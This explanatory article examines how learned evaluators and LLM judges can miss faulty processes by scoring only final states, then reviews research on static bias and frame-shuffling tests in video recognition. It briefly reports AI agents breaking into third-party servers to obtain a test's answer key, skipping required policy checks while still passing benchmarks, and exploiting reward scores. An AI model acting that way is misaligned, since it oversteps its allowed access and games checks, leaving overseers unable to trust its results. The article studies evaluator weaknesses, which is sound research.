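# Detecting Whether Learned Evaluators Judge the Process or Just the Final State

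## What is the difference between judging a process and judging its final state?

AI systems now carry out many tasks that take many steps. For example, a robot arm might clear a table, or a software agent (a language model that can call tools such as databases and payment systems) might handle a customer's complaint. A *trajectory* is the full record of such a run, with its observations, actions and any written reasoning in order. The *final state* is what remains when the run stops, such as the last video frame, the final contents of the database or the last reply.

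There are far too many runs for people to watch and judge each one. Engineers used to write a separate scoring rule for every task. Many now use a *learned evaluator*, a trained model that scores or judges behaviour. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 114 methods for robots alone. Some return a probability that the task succeeded, some a percentage of completion, and others a preference between two runs. For software agents, the usual evaluator is an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to give a verdict.

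Developers use these scores in four main ways. In training, the score is the reward, and the system shifts towards behaviour that scored well. In selection, the evaluator ranks candidate actions or runs, and the top-ranked one is used. Filtering removes poor runs from a dataset before another model learns from it, and monitoring raises an alarm during a run. An evaluator whose score trains, selects or filters behaviour is a *reward model*. As Liang and colleagues point out, selection needs only the right order among the candidates, whereas training lets a system optimise against the score and find cases where it doesn't match performance on the task.

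### Endpoint-only evaluators and their relatives

For a given task, a trajectory is a sequence τ = (s_0, a_1, s_1, …, a_T, s_T), where each s is a state and each a is an action. An evaluator f is *endpoint-only* if its score depends only on the final state, so that f(τ) = h(s_T) for some function h. Such an evaluator gives the same score to any two trajectories that end in the same state, however they reached it.

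The final state can mean the agent's last message or the state of the environment it acted on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked, when the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge that reads only the last reply and a program that checks only the database both judge only the final state, but they will disagree whenever the agent reports something it didn't do.

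An evaluator can score every step and still judge only the final state. In *PRM-as-a-Judge*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) use robot reward models that assign each state a progress value Φ between 0 and 1, and they define the progress between two states as the difference in their values. When these differences are added up over a run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If all runs start from the same state and Φ depends only on the current state, this total depends only on the final state. For example, a robot whose values are 0, 0.5, 1 and another that drops the cup halfway, with values 0, 0.5, 0.2, 1, both get a total of 1. To tell such runs apart, Ji and colleagues need further measures, such as the average gap between the best progress so far and the current progress, which is 0 for the first robot and 0.075 for the second.

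Some evaluators rely on a *surface cue*, a feature that usually accompanies success but isn't what the task requires, instead of judging the process or the final state. Suppose a robot asked to wipe up a stain sweeps a rag across the table and stops with the stain still there. Liang and colleagues observe that a score based on motion, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos still rises. Such a score is not endpoint-only, because it can differ between two runs with the same final state if one is longer or looks more like a success.

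Among runs that end in the same state, a *process-sensitive* evaluator gives a lower score to one that violates the task's requirements for how to reach that state. Its score does not change when a run reaches that state in a different way that the task allows.

### Three ways to miss a faulty process

An evaluator may never see the process, because somebody chooses which part of the record to pass on. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, calls that part the judge's view, V(τ). Her study makes each faulty run by inserting a single error into a correct run, called the *clean parent*, τ₀. If the error leaves the view unchanged, so that V(τ) = V(τ₀), a judge that relies only on its input is equally likely to flag either run. Its *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of their clean parents it flags, then has an expected value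 of zero. The subtraction is needed because a judge that flags 60% of all runs, whether faulty or correct, would catch 60% of the faulty ones without being able to distinguish them from the correct ones.

Alternatively, an evaluator may receive the steps but not use them in its score. The instruction can cause this. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gave one model the complete record under two instructions, and the model separated faulty from clean runs less well when asked only about the reply. The evaluator's design can also cause it. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP, a model that compares images with text, by averaging its representations of 32 video frames. The average is the same whatever order the frames are in, so information about their sequence is lost before scoring.

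An evaluator can also consider the process but misjudge it. A robot arm may have to pull back from a cup to get a better grip, and a score based on distance to the goal can wrongly count that retreat as lost progress. LLM judges might likewise penalize meaningless differences, so Ghafouri included 60 control runs with harmless edits, such as reordered fields or a trailing zero on a number.

These failures need different fixes. If a judge never receives the decisive step, no prompt or extra training will help. Showing more of the record will not correct a judge that is wrong about what counts as a fault. The score alone may not show which fix is needed, because the difference is zero whether the judge never received the step or received it and ignored it. One also has to check what the judge was given.

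### One refund, four runs

In an invented example, a customer asks for $40 back on a faulty kettle, and company policy says the agent must confirm eligibility before moving any money. A correct run has six steps: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue the refund, and reply. In the faulty run, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of checking eligibility, but the customer happens to be eligible, so the right amount is still refunded. Either run can instead end badly if the payment service accepts the request and then loses it, which is not the agent's fault.

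Three evaluators score the four runs. The endpoint-only evaluator gives 1 if the refund is in the customer's account and 0 otherwise. The cue-driven evaluator has learned that longer runs tend to succeed, and gives 0.1 per step. The process-sensitive evaluator uses both the steps and the account, and gives half a point for following the policy and half a point for the refund.

| | Refund arrives | Refund is lost |
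|---|---|---|
| **Eligibility checked** | endpoint-only 1; cue-driven 0.6; process-sensitive 1 | endpoint-only 0; cue-driven 0.6; process-sensitive 0.5 |
| **Check skipped** | endpoint-only 1; cue-driven 0.6; process-sensitive 0.5 | endpoint-only 0; cue-driven 0.6; process-sensitive 0 |

Reading down a column holds the final state fixed and changes the process. The endpoint-only score does not move, and that is the comparison that exposes it. Reading along a row holds the agent's conduct fixed and changes the result, and here the endpoint-only score behaves well while the cue-driven one stays at 0.6. Only the process-sensitive score moves in both directions. (An evaluator that cared about conduct alone would move down the columns and never along the rows, and would be no help in finding out whether the customer got the money.)

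On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the endpoint-only and process-sensitive evaluators both give 1 and 0, so a test set of plainly good and plainly bad runs cannot distinguish them. The other diagonal compares a lucky payment with a careful failure. The endpoint-only evaluator scores the lucky payment higher, while the process-sensitive one happens to score the two equally, though a different weighting could favor either one. The company must decide how heavily to penalize a skipped check relative to a lost refund.

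The second order look-up keeps the runs the same length. If the agent had left out the eligibility check without replacing it, the faulty run would have five steps, and the cue-driven evaluator would give it 0.5 against 0.6 for the correct run, as if it had detected the missing check. However, an evaluator that penalizes repetition would also mark the faulty run down for the repeated look-up. Another correct run, with both the eligibility check and an unnecessary extra look-up, distinguishes these evaluators from a process-sensitive one. The cue-driven score rises to 0.7, the score from the evaluator that penalizes repetition falls, and the process-sensitive score stays at 1.

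### When the final state is enough

Judging only the final state is right when any route is acceptable and the final state shows everything that matters. If the task is to sort a list, for example, the evaluator only needs to check that the list ends up sorted. Much of programming comes close to meeting these conditions, because tests can establish whether new code fixes a fault without breaking what worked before.

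Benchmark designers can also write tasks that suit final-state judging. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Each task has only one final database that is correct under the company's policy and the customer's wishes. A program compares the agent's final database with the correct one and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information. This check is fast and objective, and it leaves the agent free to choose its method. As *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) points out, many trajectories may be correct if they lead to the target state. However, Yao and colleagues concede that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient. An agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still pass.

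The difference is clearest when an agent skips a required check. Ghafouri deleted a required laboratory test from 38 runs in which an agent placed orders in a simulated hospital record system. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38, since nothing in the orders showed that the agent had placed them without the test.

Rule violations can be common among runs that end well. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined the τ-bench successes of three language models and found that between 27% and 78% were "corrupt successes", in which the agent reached the correct end state but committed at least one violation along the way. An LLM judge identified these cases, but a manual review of all 131 in the airline tasks confirmed about 94% of them, so the judge's errors cannot account for the result. The violations ranged from carrying out a forbidden action to misquoting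 the policy to the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar pattern on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score contained a procedural violation. Some violations, such as sending text and a tool call in the same message, break the protocol but may harm no one. These figures therefore show how much a final-state check misses, but are a poor guide to how much harm results.

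An evaluator misses side effects that fall outside the state it inspects. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a security incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into third-party servers to get the answer key to a test. Someone checking only the answers would have marked them correct. In robotics, the problem can be as simple as a camera pointing the wrong way. In the videos that Liang and colleagues labelled, over a third of single camera views did not fully show whether the robot had done the task.

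A run can also reach the correct final state by luck. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents under impossible tasks, asks evaluators to distinguish robust compliance from runs that "merely happen to terminate safely". Luck is a somewhat weaker objection than the others, because an agent that relies on it tends to fail eventually. If nine in ten customers who ask for a refund are eligible, an agent that never checks eligibility will end correctly 90% of the time and an agent that always checks will end correctly 100% of the time, so enough final states will show the gap. This works only if the test includes ineligible customers, and it doesn't help evaluators judge a single run. A filter that keeps every run with a correct final state will keep 90 of every 100 runs by the agent that never checks and pass them on as training examples.

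### Valid routes that look wrong

Judging the process can penalise a run merely for being unusual. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing trajectory evaluators for comparing each run with a single reference path, although most open-ended tasks have several good ones. In a simulated support desk, Mohammadi tested a checker that required a fixed sequence of tools. It caught all 50 faults in which the agent had called the wrong tool and raised no false alarms on the scripted correct runs. Applied to a real agent, however, it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that his ordinary rule checker had passed. The scripted runs could not reveal this problem because they all followed the expected sequence.

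Anthropic concludes that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Final-state checks can also penalize unforeseen solutions. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's models, "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that led to what Anthropic considers a better result for the customer, though perhaps not for the airline. Anthropic's sample design for grading a refund task combines both approaches. It checks that the refund went through and requires a few tool calls, including identity verification, but mostly leaves the rest open. That seems the right division where the rules are explicit, but it depends on somebody having written down which steps are compulsory. A list of required calls will also still pass an agent that makes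 a call and ignores the result.

### The comparison with video recognition

Researchers in video recognition met a similar problem when their models identified an action from its setting, for instance by labelling a clip as football because it showed a pitch. The same kinds of test are worth trying on evaluators that judge only the final state, and the two problems sometimes overlap. Wybitul and colleagues found that models could often match videos of household chores to the right description by recognising objects, without understanding the order of events. However, a perfect recogniser could ignore the pitch, because people also play football in other places, whereas an evaluator should not ignore a refund in the customer's account, because the refund is part of what the customer asked for. A video researcher can therefore change the background and expect the label to stay the same, but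 a change in the final state should often change an evaluator's score. The corresponding test for an evaluator keeps the final state fixed and changes the steps leading to it.

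## How was it shown that video models label actions from the scene?

Action recognition is the task of naming what someone is doing in a short video. In the late 2010s, researchers commonly measured progress on three collections of labelled clips: HMDB51 (about 6,800 clips of 51 actions), UCF101 (about 13,300 clips of 101 actions) and Kinetics (more than 300,000 clips of 400 actions). Networks designed to follow movement scored well, but researchers could not tell from the scores whether the networks had used movement at all.

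Many video clips reveal the action even without motion. *RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018) points out that "playing piano" is the only class in UCF101 with pianos in it, so a piano detector can pick it out. A basketball court likewise separates dunking from juggling a football. A model has a *static bias* if it relies on what single frames show, such as background or clothing, rather than motion. A piano is good evidence of piano playing, so using such clues isn't a mistake in itself. But when every test clip contains the usual clue, a model that recognises playing and a model that recognises pianos get the same score.

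### How much a still frame gives away

The simplest check is to remove the movement and measure how much accuracy is left. Li, Li and Vasconcelos cite a network that reached 85% on UCF101 from three still frames per clip. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations in the Background* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites similar baselines of 83% on UCF101 and 71% on Kinetics from three frames, but only 49% on HMDB51 from eight, so stills from HMDB51 seem to contain less information about the action.

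Those networks learned from stills, so their scores show that a model can label most of UCF101 without movement, but a network that learned from whole clips might still use it. In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tested C3D, a network that learned from clips and processes 16 consecutive frames at once. They replaced each test clip with a single frame repeated 16 times. Accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. These drops seem to show how much movement contributed to accuracy.

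Huang and colleagues argued that these figures were far too high. A frozen clip is unlike anything in C3D's training data, so accuracy might fall because the input is unfamiliar. The frame might also be uninformative, such as one showing only empty ice from the middle of a skating clip.

To deal with the strangeness, they trained a second network to turn one frame into a 16-frame clip. It learned, without action labels, to produce clips that caused similar internal activity in C3D to real clips. Since it received only one frame, any movement it added was inferred from appearance. To avoid bad frames, they ran C3D on many candidate frames and kept the one that gave the most confident prediction, a choice that does not depend on frame order. With both corrections, the gap shrank to 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics, which showed that most of the apparent effect of movement had come from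 the test itself.

Huang and colleagues found that scores on the full clip and the single frame differed by less than one point for about 40% of the UCF101 classes and 35% of the Kinetics classes. Recognizing "walking with dog" required no movement, presumably because the dog was in the picture, but recognizing push-ups and juggling did. The corrected gaps are upper limits on what movement contributed, and they apply only to C3D. Huang and colleagues also used the correct label to help pick the frame, which beat the original Kinetics result by 11 points, but knowing the label made this easier because it allows the model several tries at each clip, with only the successful one kept.

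### Measuring the bias of a dataset

Li, Li and Vasconcelos turned from the model to the dataset. They define the *representation bias* of a dataset D towards a representation φ (a way of describing a video, such as by the objects in it) as

B(D, φ) = ln( M(D, φ) / M_rnd ).

Here M(D, φ) is the best accuracy any algorithm can reach on D using only φ, and M_rnd is the accuracy of random guessing. A bias of 0 means using φ is no better than guessing.

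To measure this bias, they took three image networks trained on photographs to recognise objects, types of place and attributes of people. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to name the action from the network's features, and averaged its scores over 25 frames of each clip. The accuracies below are calculated from their biases and chance levels, using M = M_rnd × e^B. KTH is a small early dataset, and Diving48 is one they created.

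| Dataset | Classes | Object bias | Accuracy from objects | Scene bias | Accuracy from scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 74% | 1.39 | 68% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 47% | 2.92 | 37% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 76% | 4.09 | 60% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 23% | 3.96 | 13% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 9% | 1.26 | 7% |

On UCF101, features for recognising places are enough to identify the action in 60% of clips, compared with 1% by guessing. A larger dataset of the same kind would not fix this problem. Li, Li and Vasconcelos compare this to a researcher who owns only coins that land heads 30% of the time. More tosses would make the researcher more certain of the 30% figure without showing how coins in general behave.

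The bias is the logarithm of how many times better than guessing a static description does, so its highest possible value grows with the number of classes. A higher bias therefore doesn't always mean that a static description labels more clips correctly. Kinetics is the most biased dataset by this measure, but object features label only 23% of its clips correctly, compared with 76% in UCF101. KTH and Diving48 have almost the same object bias, although object features label 74% of clips correctly in KTH and 9% in Diving48.

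Diving48 was an attempt to build a dataset without static clues. It has 18,404 clips of competitive dives, and each of its 48 classes is a combination of take-off, somersaults, twists and body position. Every clip has a board, a pool, spectators and a diver, so none of these identifies the dive. A still-frame network of the type that scored 85% on UCF101 reached only 17% on Diving48. C3D's accuracy rose from 12% with 8 frames to 28% with 64, which suggests that longer movements matter, though a longer input is also more likely to include a revealing frame.

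The measured biases are minimums, because bias is defined by the best algorithm for each representation and Li, Li and Vasconcelos tried only one. They also left out some static clues, such as whether a diver is tucked or straight, which a still frame can show and which partly defines the class. *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021) raises a different worry about Diving48, whose designers divided each competition's clips between the training and test sets, hoping to avoid a bias towards particular competitions. This split cannot test whether a model recognises a dive at a pool it did not see in training. By then the best methods had reached about 80% on Diving48, but it is unclear how much of that depends on familiar venues.

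### Separating the actor from the scene

Researchers use *counterfactual pairs* to find out what a particular model does with a particular clip, since they can't tell this from a dataset's bias. The two inputs in a pair differ in the feature being tested and are otherwise as similar as possible.

Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) masked the people out of Kinetics and retrained a network on what remained. In some masked frames, it is still obvious that someone is parasailing or driving a tractor. They also describe a clip on a football pitch that leading networks labelled as shooting a goal, whatever the person was doing. Their test set, Mimetics, shows people miming actions without the usual setting. The footage is unedited, so it contains no badly cut-out figures. However, a mime may exaggerate the movement and has no real violin or ball, so a low score could have several causes.

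The Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT), which Chung, Wu and Russakovsky introduced in 2022, makes three edited versions of a clip. In the background-only version, software erases the people and fills the holes with plausible scenery, a process called inpainting. The human-only version keeps the people and paints everything else a single colour. The background-swapped version places the people in front of an emptied background from a clip of a different action. HAT has four metrics:

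- **Background-Only Ratio (BOR)** is the accuracy on background-only clips divided by the accuracy on the originals.
- **Human-Only Ratio (HOR)** is the accuracy on human-only clips divided by the accuracy on the originals.
- **Swap Human Accuracy (SHAcc)** is the share of swapped clips that the model labels with the person's action.
- **Swap Background Error (SBErr)** measures how often the model labels a swapped clip with the action that belongs to the background.

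Researchers calculate SBErr in two ways. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) divides by the number of swapped clips the model got wrong, while *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) divides by the total number of swapped clips.

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 original clips correctly, 56 of the background-only versions and 32 of the human-only versions. Its BOR is 56/80 = 70% and its HOR is 32/80 = 40%. The two can add up to more than 100% because either part may be enough to identify some clips. Of 100 swapped clips, the model labels 20 with the person's action, 40 with the background's action and 40 with something else. Its SHAcc is 20%. Its SBErr is 40/80 = 50% as a share of the 80 errors, or 40/100 = 40% as a share of all clips, so figures from different papers may not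 be comparable.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied these metrics to TimeSformer, a video network that classified 92% of the original UCF101 clips correctly. Its BOR was 69% and its HOR 29%, so it identified the action in about 64% of clips with the people removed and about 27% of clips showing only the people. Its BOR was 77% even on 32 Kinetics classes that other researchers had selected because people struggle to recognise them when the frames are out of order.

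Each swapped clip shows a person doing one action against a background associated with another. Zhou and colleagues found that a conventional classifier, choosing from 400 labels, named the person's action in 12% of clips and the background's action in 26%. With a choice of five labels (the person's action, the background's action and three others), it chose the person's action 36% of the time and the background's 55%. InternVL3-78B, a language model that accepts video, chose the person's action 46% of the time and the background's 48%. When InternVL3 was given more frames, its answers shifted towards the person's action. Larger versions of the model identified the person's action more often but did not choose the background's action less often.

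Backgrounds influence the label more when they are distinctive. Zhou and colleagues also tested CLIP on only the middle frame of each video, so it had no movement to use. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time. When the background came from a video of someone playing the clarinet, which people do in many different places, CLIP never gave clarinet playing as the answer.

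### Clothing and equipment mislead too

A model that ignores the background might still name an action from a swimsuit or a guitar. To separate these cues from movement, Li, Liu and colleagues built two test sets. In SCUBA, they keep the actor and replace the background. Frame t of the new clip is

x̂_t = m_t ⊙ x_t + (1 − m_t) ⊙ z,

where x_t is the original frame, m_t is a mask that equals 1 on the actor and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and z is a background image that stays the same throughout. The backgrounds are photographs of places, computer-generated paintings and random stripes. In SCUFO, they take one frame of a SCUBA clip and repeat it, so that the actor's appearance remains and the movement is gone. High accuracy is good on SCUBA and bad on SCUFO. Their results for Swin-T, a video network of the time, were as follows.

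| Dataset | Original test set | SCUBA | SCUFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 74% | 42% | 18% |
| HMDB51 | 74% | 44% | 20% |
| UCF101 | 96% | 42% | 6% |

On Kinetics, Swin-T named the action in 18% of clips that had neither the right background nor any movement, whereas guessing would give 0.25%. Li, Liu and colleagues also report *contrasted accuracy*, which counts a SCUBA clip only if the model gets it right and gets its motionless copy wrong. Swin-T got 42% of the Kinetics SCUBA clips right, but its contrasted accuracy was 26%, so more than a third of the clips it got right were ones it could also label without movement. UniformerV2, which had learned partly from still images, was more accurate on the original Kinetics clips, at 88%, but did worse in this respect, labelling 44% of SCUFO clips correctly.

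However, a still frame of an actor can be a valid clue to the action. A frame of someone upside down with their hands on the floor, for example, is good evidence of a handstand. SCUFO penalizes a correct answer based on that posture just as it penalizes one based on a swimsuit.

Li, Liu and colleagues made clips in which a person's appearance suggested the wrong action. They took HMDB51 clips on striped backgrounds and pasted a still figure, cut from one frame of a different action, beside the moving actor in every frame. In one example, a golfer swings next to a motionless tennis player. The correct label was still the moving actor's action. Swin-T's accuracy fell from 41% to 37%. Accuracy fell slightly more for a model they had trained to ignore backgrounds, so this training did not prevent the error.

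They take this as evidence that clothing and equipment mislead the model, and together with the SCUFO results it probably is. The drop alone is weaker evidence, because an extra figure might confuse the model whatever the figure was wearing. A frozen figure unconnected to any action would have been a useful control. The frozen figure's effect was also modest, since Swin-T favoured the moving person's action 85% of the time when Li, Liu and colleagues compared only the two actions present in the clip.

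### Minimal pairs

Editing leaves visible signs in a clip. A *minimal pair* can avoid them by using two ordinary videos that show different events with the same people, objects and setting. In *TimeBlind*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 600 such pairs to test language models that accept video. People recorded more than half of the videos for this purpose, and the rest came from the internet or simulations.

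In a pair of videos, a girl in a park might speed up in one and slow down in the other. Each pair comes with two questions, such as "Does the girl gradually speed up?" and "Does the girl gradually slow down?", and the right answer to each differs between the videos. Asking both questions about both videos gives four trials. Ordinary accuracy counts each trial separately. Video accuracy requires answering both questions correctly for one video, question accuracy requires answering one question correctly for both videos, and instance accuracy requires answering all four trials correctly.

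Some simple strategies get the following scores.

| Strategy | Ordinary | Video | Question | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer that the girl speeds up in both videos | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin for each trial | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

A model that ignores the videos, or uses only what they have in common, will answer a question the same way for both, so one answer must be wrong. Its question accuracy is therefore zero, even though its ordinary accuracy can look respectable. Random guessing does slightly better, with a (1/2)⁴ chance of getting all four answers right.

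Li, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right on 77% of individual trials but on only 46% of instances. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, got 48% of instances right, and people got 98%. To check that the pairs required the video, they also tested GPT-5 with the questions alone, with one random frame, and with the frames in scrambled order. Its instance accuracy was 1.5%, 4.5% and 3.0%, respectively. These scores are below the 6.25% expected from random guessing because a model that cannot tell the videos apart and answers consistently fails every pair.

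The controls make it unlikely that GPT-5 got its 46% from the wording or the scenery, but they don't explain the pairs it missed. The standard test gave the models only one frame per second, and a shaking cup can look still at that rate. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 56% at five frames per second but fell back to 50% at ten, so sparse sampling accounts for only part of the gap. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

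The same scoring works for an evaluator that reads a faulty run and its clean parent. The evaluator gets credit for a pair only if it flags the faulty run and passes the clean one, so an evaluator that flags everything scores zero. Unlike with paired discrimination, random guessing can earn credit under this score. An evaluator that flags 60% of runs at random gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs right, so a pair score means little without its chance level.

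### What can go wrong with altered videos

The experiment with C3D showed how much of a fall in accuracy can come from strange input, and SCUBA has the same problem. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested TSM, which labelled 45% of HMDB51 actions correctly when the actors were in front of photographs and 27% when they were in front of stripes, although neither background was related to the action. Swin-T showed the opposite pattern on UCF101, with 38% in front of photographs and 55% in front of stripes. Perhaps photographs of real places lead Swin-T to a wrong action, while stripes disrupt TSM. The choice of replacement background can matter nearly as much as the bias under test. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that HOR may not be a suitable measure for a similar reason, because networks are rarely shown people against a single flat colour.

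Wrong answers are better evidence when they favor a particular label. If a clip with a swapped background merely confused a classifier with 400 labels, we wouldn't expect its errors to favor the background's action. The classifier that Zhou and colleagues tested gave that label 26% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it was using the background.

Separating people from the background can also fail. For UCF101, Li, Liu and colleagues had only rectangular boxes around the people, and they acknowledge that some useful background remained inside the boxes. For HMDB51 they had outlines of the people, which may cut off a ball or a bow that the action needs. An inpainted background could instead retain some of the person's movement if a faint smear remains where the person was and moves as they did. SCUBA videos can also look odd when the original camera moved. For example, if it followed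 a runner, the runner now appears to run in place in front of a photograph.

Li, Liu and colleagues had paid workers check their clips, and the workers recognised the action in 85% to 96% of them. But the workers only had to say whether a clip showed a given action, while the models had to choose among dozens or hundreds. The comparison with the original test sets is also uneven, because only some clips had usable outlines, and for UCF101 these covered 24 of the 101 actions. ARAS, a collection of real footage of actions in unusual places, is therefore a useful check. Swin-T scored 60% on it, compared with 42% on SCUBA and 74% on ordinary Kinetics clips. The bias is real, but the synthetic clips probably exaggerate how much it reduces accuracy in practice.

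*VITATECS* (2023), a test set for models that connect video with language, treats completely separating movement from appearance as infeasible. A person who jumps has bent knees in one frame and feet off the ground in another, so removing every static sign of the jump would also remove the movement.

Finally, a test covers only the cues that somebody thought to vary. Work on static bias had concentrated on backgrounds before Li, Liu and colleagues turned to the actor's appearance, and a model could pass the background test by relying on clothes. Minimal pairs have the same problem. Two people reviewed every TimeBlind pair for unintended differences, and GPT-5 was not trained on the pairs, so it could not have learned from them any differences the reviewers missed. A model trained on such pairs might learn those differences. For instance, if a film crew always recorded the slow version last,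 the model could learn to tell slow from fast by the fading daylight.

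## What does shuffling the frames reveal, and what can it not reveal?

Minimal pairs take time to film, and edited clips can look odd. A *shuffling test* takes much less work. It compares a model's output on the same frames in their original order and in a scrambled order. Both versions show the same backgrounds, clothes and equipment. If a model labels 80% of clips correctly in order and 50% out of order, frame order must have affected its answers.

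If accuracy stays at 80% after the frames are shuffled, the model may ignore order, or the task may not need it. A person can recognise piano playing from shuffled frames and immediately notice that they are shuffled. That person will score the same as a network that averages the frames and cannot detect the shuffling.

### Which questions need order?

A model can sometimes answer a question about movement without knowing the order of the frames. For example, a car that is speeding up might appear at 0, 1, 3 and 6 metres along a road in four frames, while a car that is slowing down might appear at 0, 3, 5 and 6 metres. If every car in the dataset drives from left to right, a model can tell the two apart from an unordered set of frames, because the accelerating car's positions bunch together at the left and the braking car's at the right. Playing the accelerating clip backwards removes this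 clue, because the car now slows down, moving from 6 to 3, 1 and 0 metres, but the set of frames is the same.

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, turn this idea into a definition. Let M(V) be the frames of a video V without their order, q the question and y the correct answer. A dataset makes order necessary for telling answer c from answer c′ if

P(M(V) | q, y = c) = P(M(V) | q, y = c′),

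which means that any unordered set of frames is equally likely under either answer. A model that receives only shuffled frames then cannot choose between the two answers better than by always giving the more common one. Few collections of ordinary footage satisfy this condition. When shuffling has no effect, researchers therefore need some other way to find out whether order would have helped, such as giving the same shuffled clips to someone who can certainly use it.

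### Testing people instead of networks

In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) tested people to find the action classes that need order. Comparing whole videos with single frames would not have isolated order, because a single frame also loses most of the appearance. Measuring how far a network's accuracy fell on shuffled frames would have tied the list to that network, and a class might have seemed not to need order merely because the network couldn't use it.

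Shuffled video is uncomfortable to watch, and viewers see movements between frames that never happened. To prevent this, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues showed the frames one at a time, alternating between two halves of a canvas and keeping the other half black. People saw every image but no movement, real or false. They then chose the action from 5 to 15 similar options. For a barbecue video, the alternatives were other kinds of cooking.

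The classes came from Kinetics and from Something-Something, a dataset of 174 generic actions such as covering one object with another. People watched between 15 and 30 videos per class. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues selected a class if people recognised it more than 70% of the time in the original order and their accuracy fell by more than 40 points for Kinetics, or 60 points for Something-Something, when the frames were shuffled. They also added classes that had caused more than 20% of the confusions, because testing whether plugging can be told from unplugging requires both classes.

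This produced the Temporal Dataset, with 32 classes from Kinetics, 18 from Something-Something and about 35,000 videos. Shuffling reduced people's accuracy most on ski jumping, by 73 points, because they confused it with other kinds of skiing. People could still recognize most classes after shuffling, even in Something-Something, whose designers had tried to stop objects from giving the action away. The boundary between temporal and static classes is rough, though. With 15 videos per class, one answer changes a class's accuracy by almost 7 points, and one class (lifting one end of an object and letting it drop) appears both in the Temporal Dataset and in the set of 50 "static" classes that Sevilla-Lara and colleagues used for comparison.

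They then gave each network a temporal score, its average accuracy on the temporal classes minus its average accuracy on the static ones. They tested each network on ordinary images and on optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moved between frames.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy, images | Temporal score, images | Ordinary accuracy, flow | Temporal score, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
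| R2D | 32% | 1.1 | 22% | 8.7 |
| R(2+1)D | 45% | 4.2 | 42% | 9.5 |
| I3D | 52% | 3.6 | 43% | 6.3 |
| R3D | 50% | 5.2 | 46% | 7.4 |

I3D had the best ordinary accuracy on images but a lower temporal score than R3D or R(2+1)D. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues suggest that its early training on photographs favoured static classes. R2D is a problem for the method because it looks at each frame separately, yet on images it did about as well on the temporal classes as on the static ones. Networks may find clues in still frames that people miss, so a network may not need frame order to recognise a class that people cannot recognise when the frames are shuffled.

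A network's sensitivity to frame order can also depend on its training, not just its design. A network trained on temporal classes lost much more accuracy under shuffling than one of the same design trained on static classes.

### Shuffling video-language models

Researchers now mostly test language models that answer questions about video. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 32 frames of each video from 51 multiple-choice benchmarks to Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B. When the frames were shuffled, the models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) found much the same with two sizes of an older model, LLaVA-OneVision. It kept more than 82% of its accuracy on every benchmark (they count nine, but their table lists eight) and at least 95% on six of them.

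The percentage of accuracy a model keeps can make the effect of shuffling look smaller than it is, because guessing alone gets some answers right. On TVBench, a benchmark designed to require frame order, the smaller LLaVA-OneVision kept 84% of its original 45% accuracy, so it must have scored about 38% with shuffled frames. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the score for guessing on TVBench at about 32%. Shuffling therefore cut the model's margin over guessing by more than half, from about 14 points to 6.

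The 96% median also has clear exceptions. Song and colleagues looked separately at 15 benchmarks whose designers claim to test temporal reasoning. On six of these, the models kept over 90% of their accuracy after the frames were shuffled. But the benchmarks that resisted simpler shortcuts tended to depend on frame order too. Seven of the 15 had resisted all the simpler shortcuts, such as guessing from the answer options or from one frame, and on six of those seven, shuffling reduced accuracy by at least a quarter.

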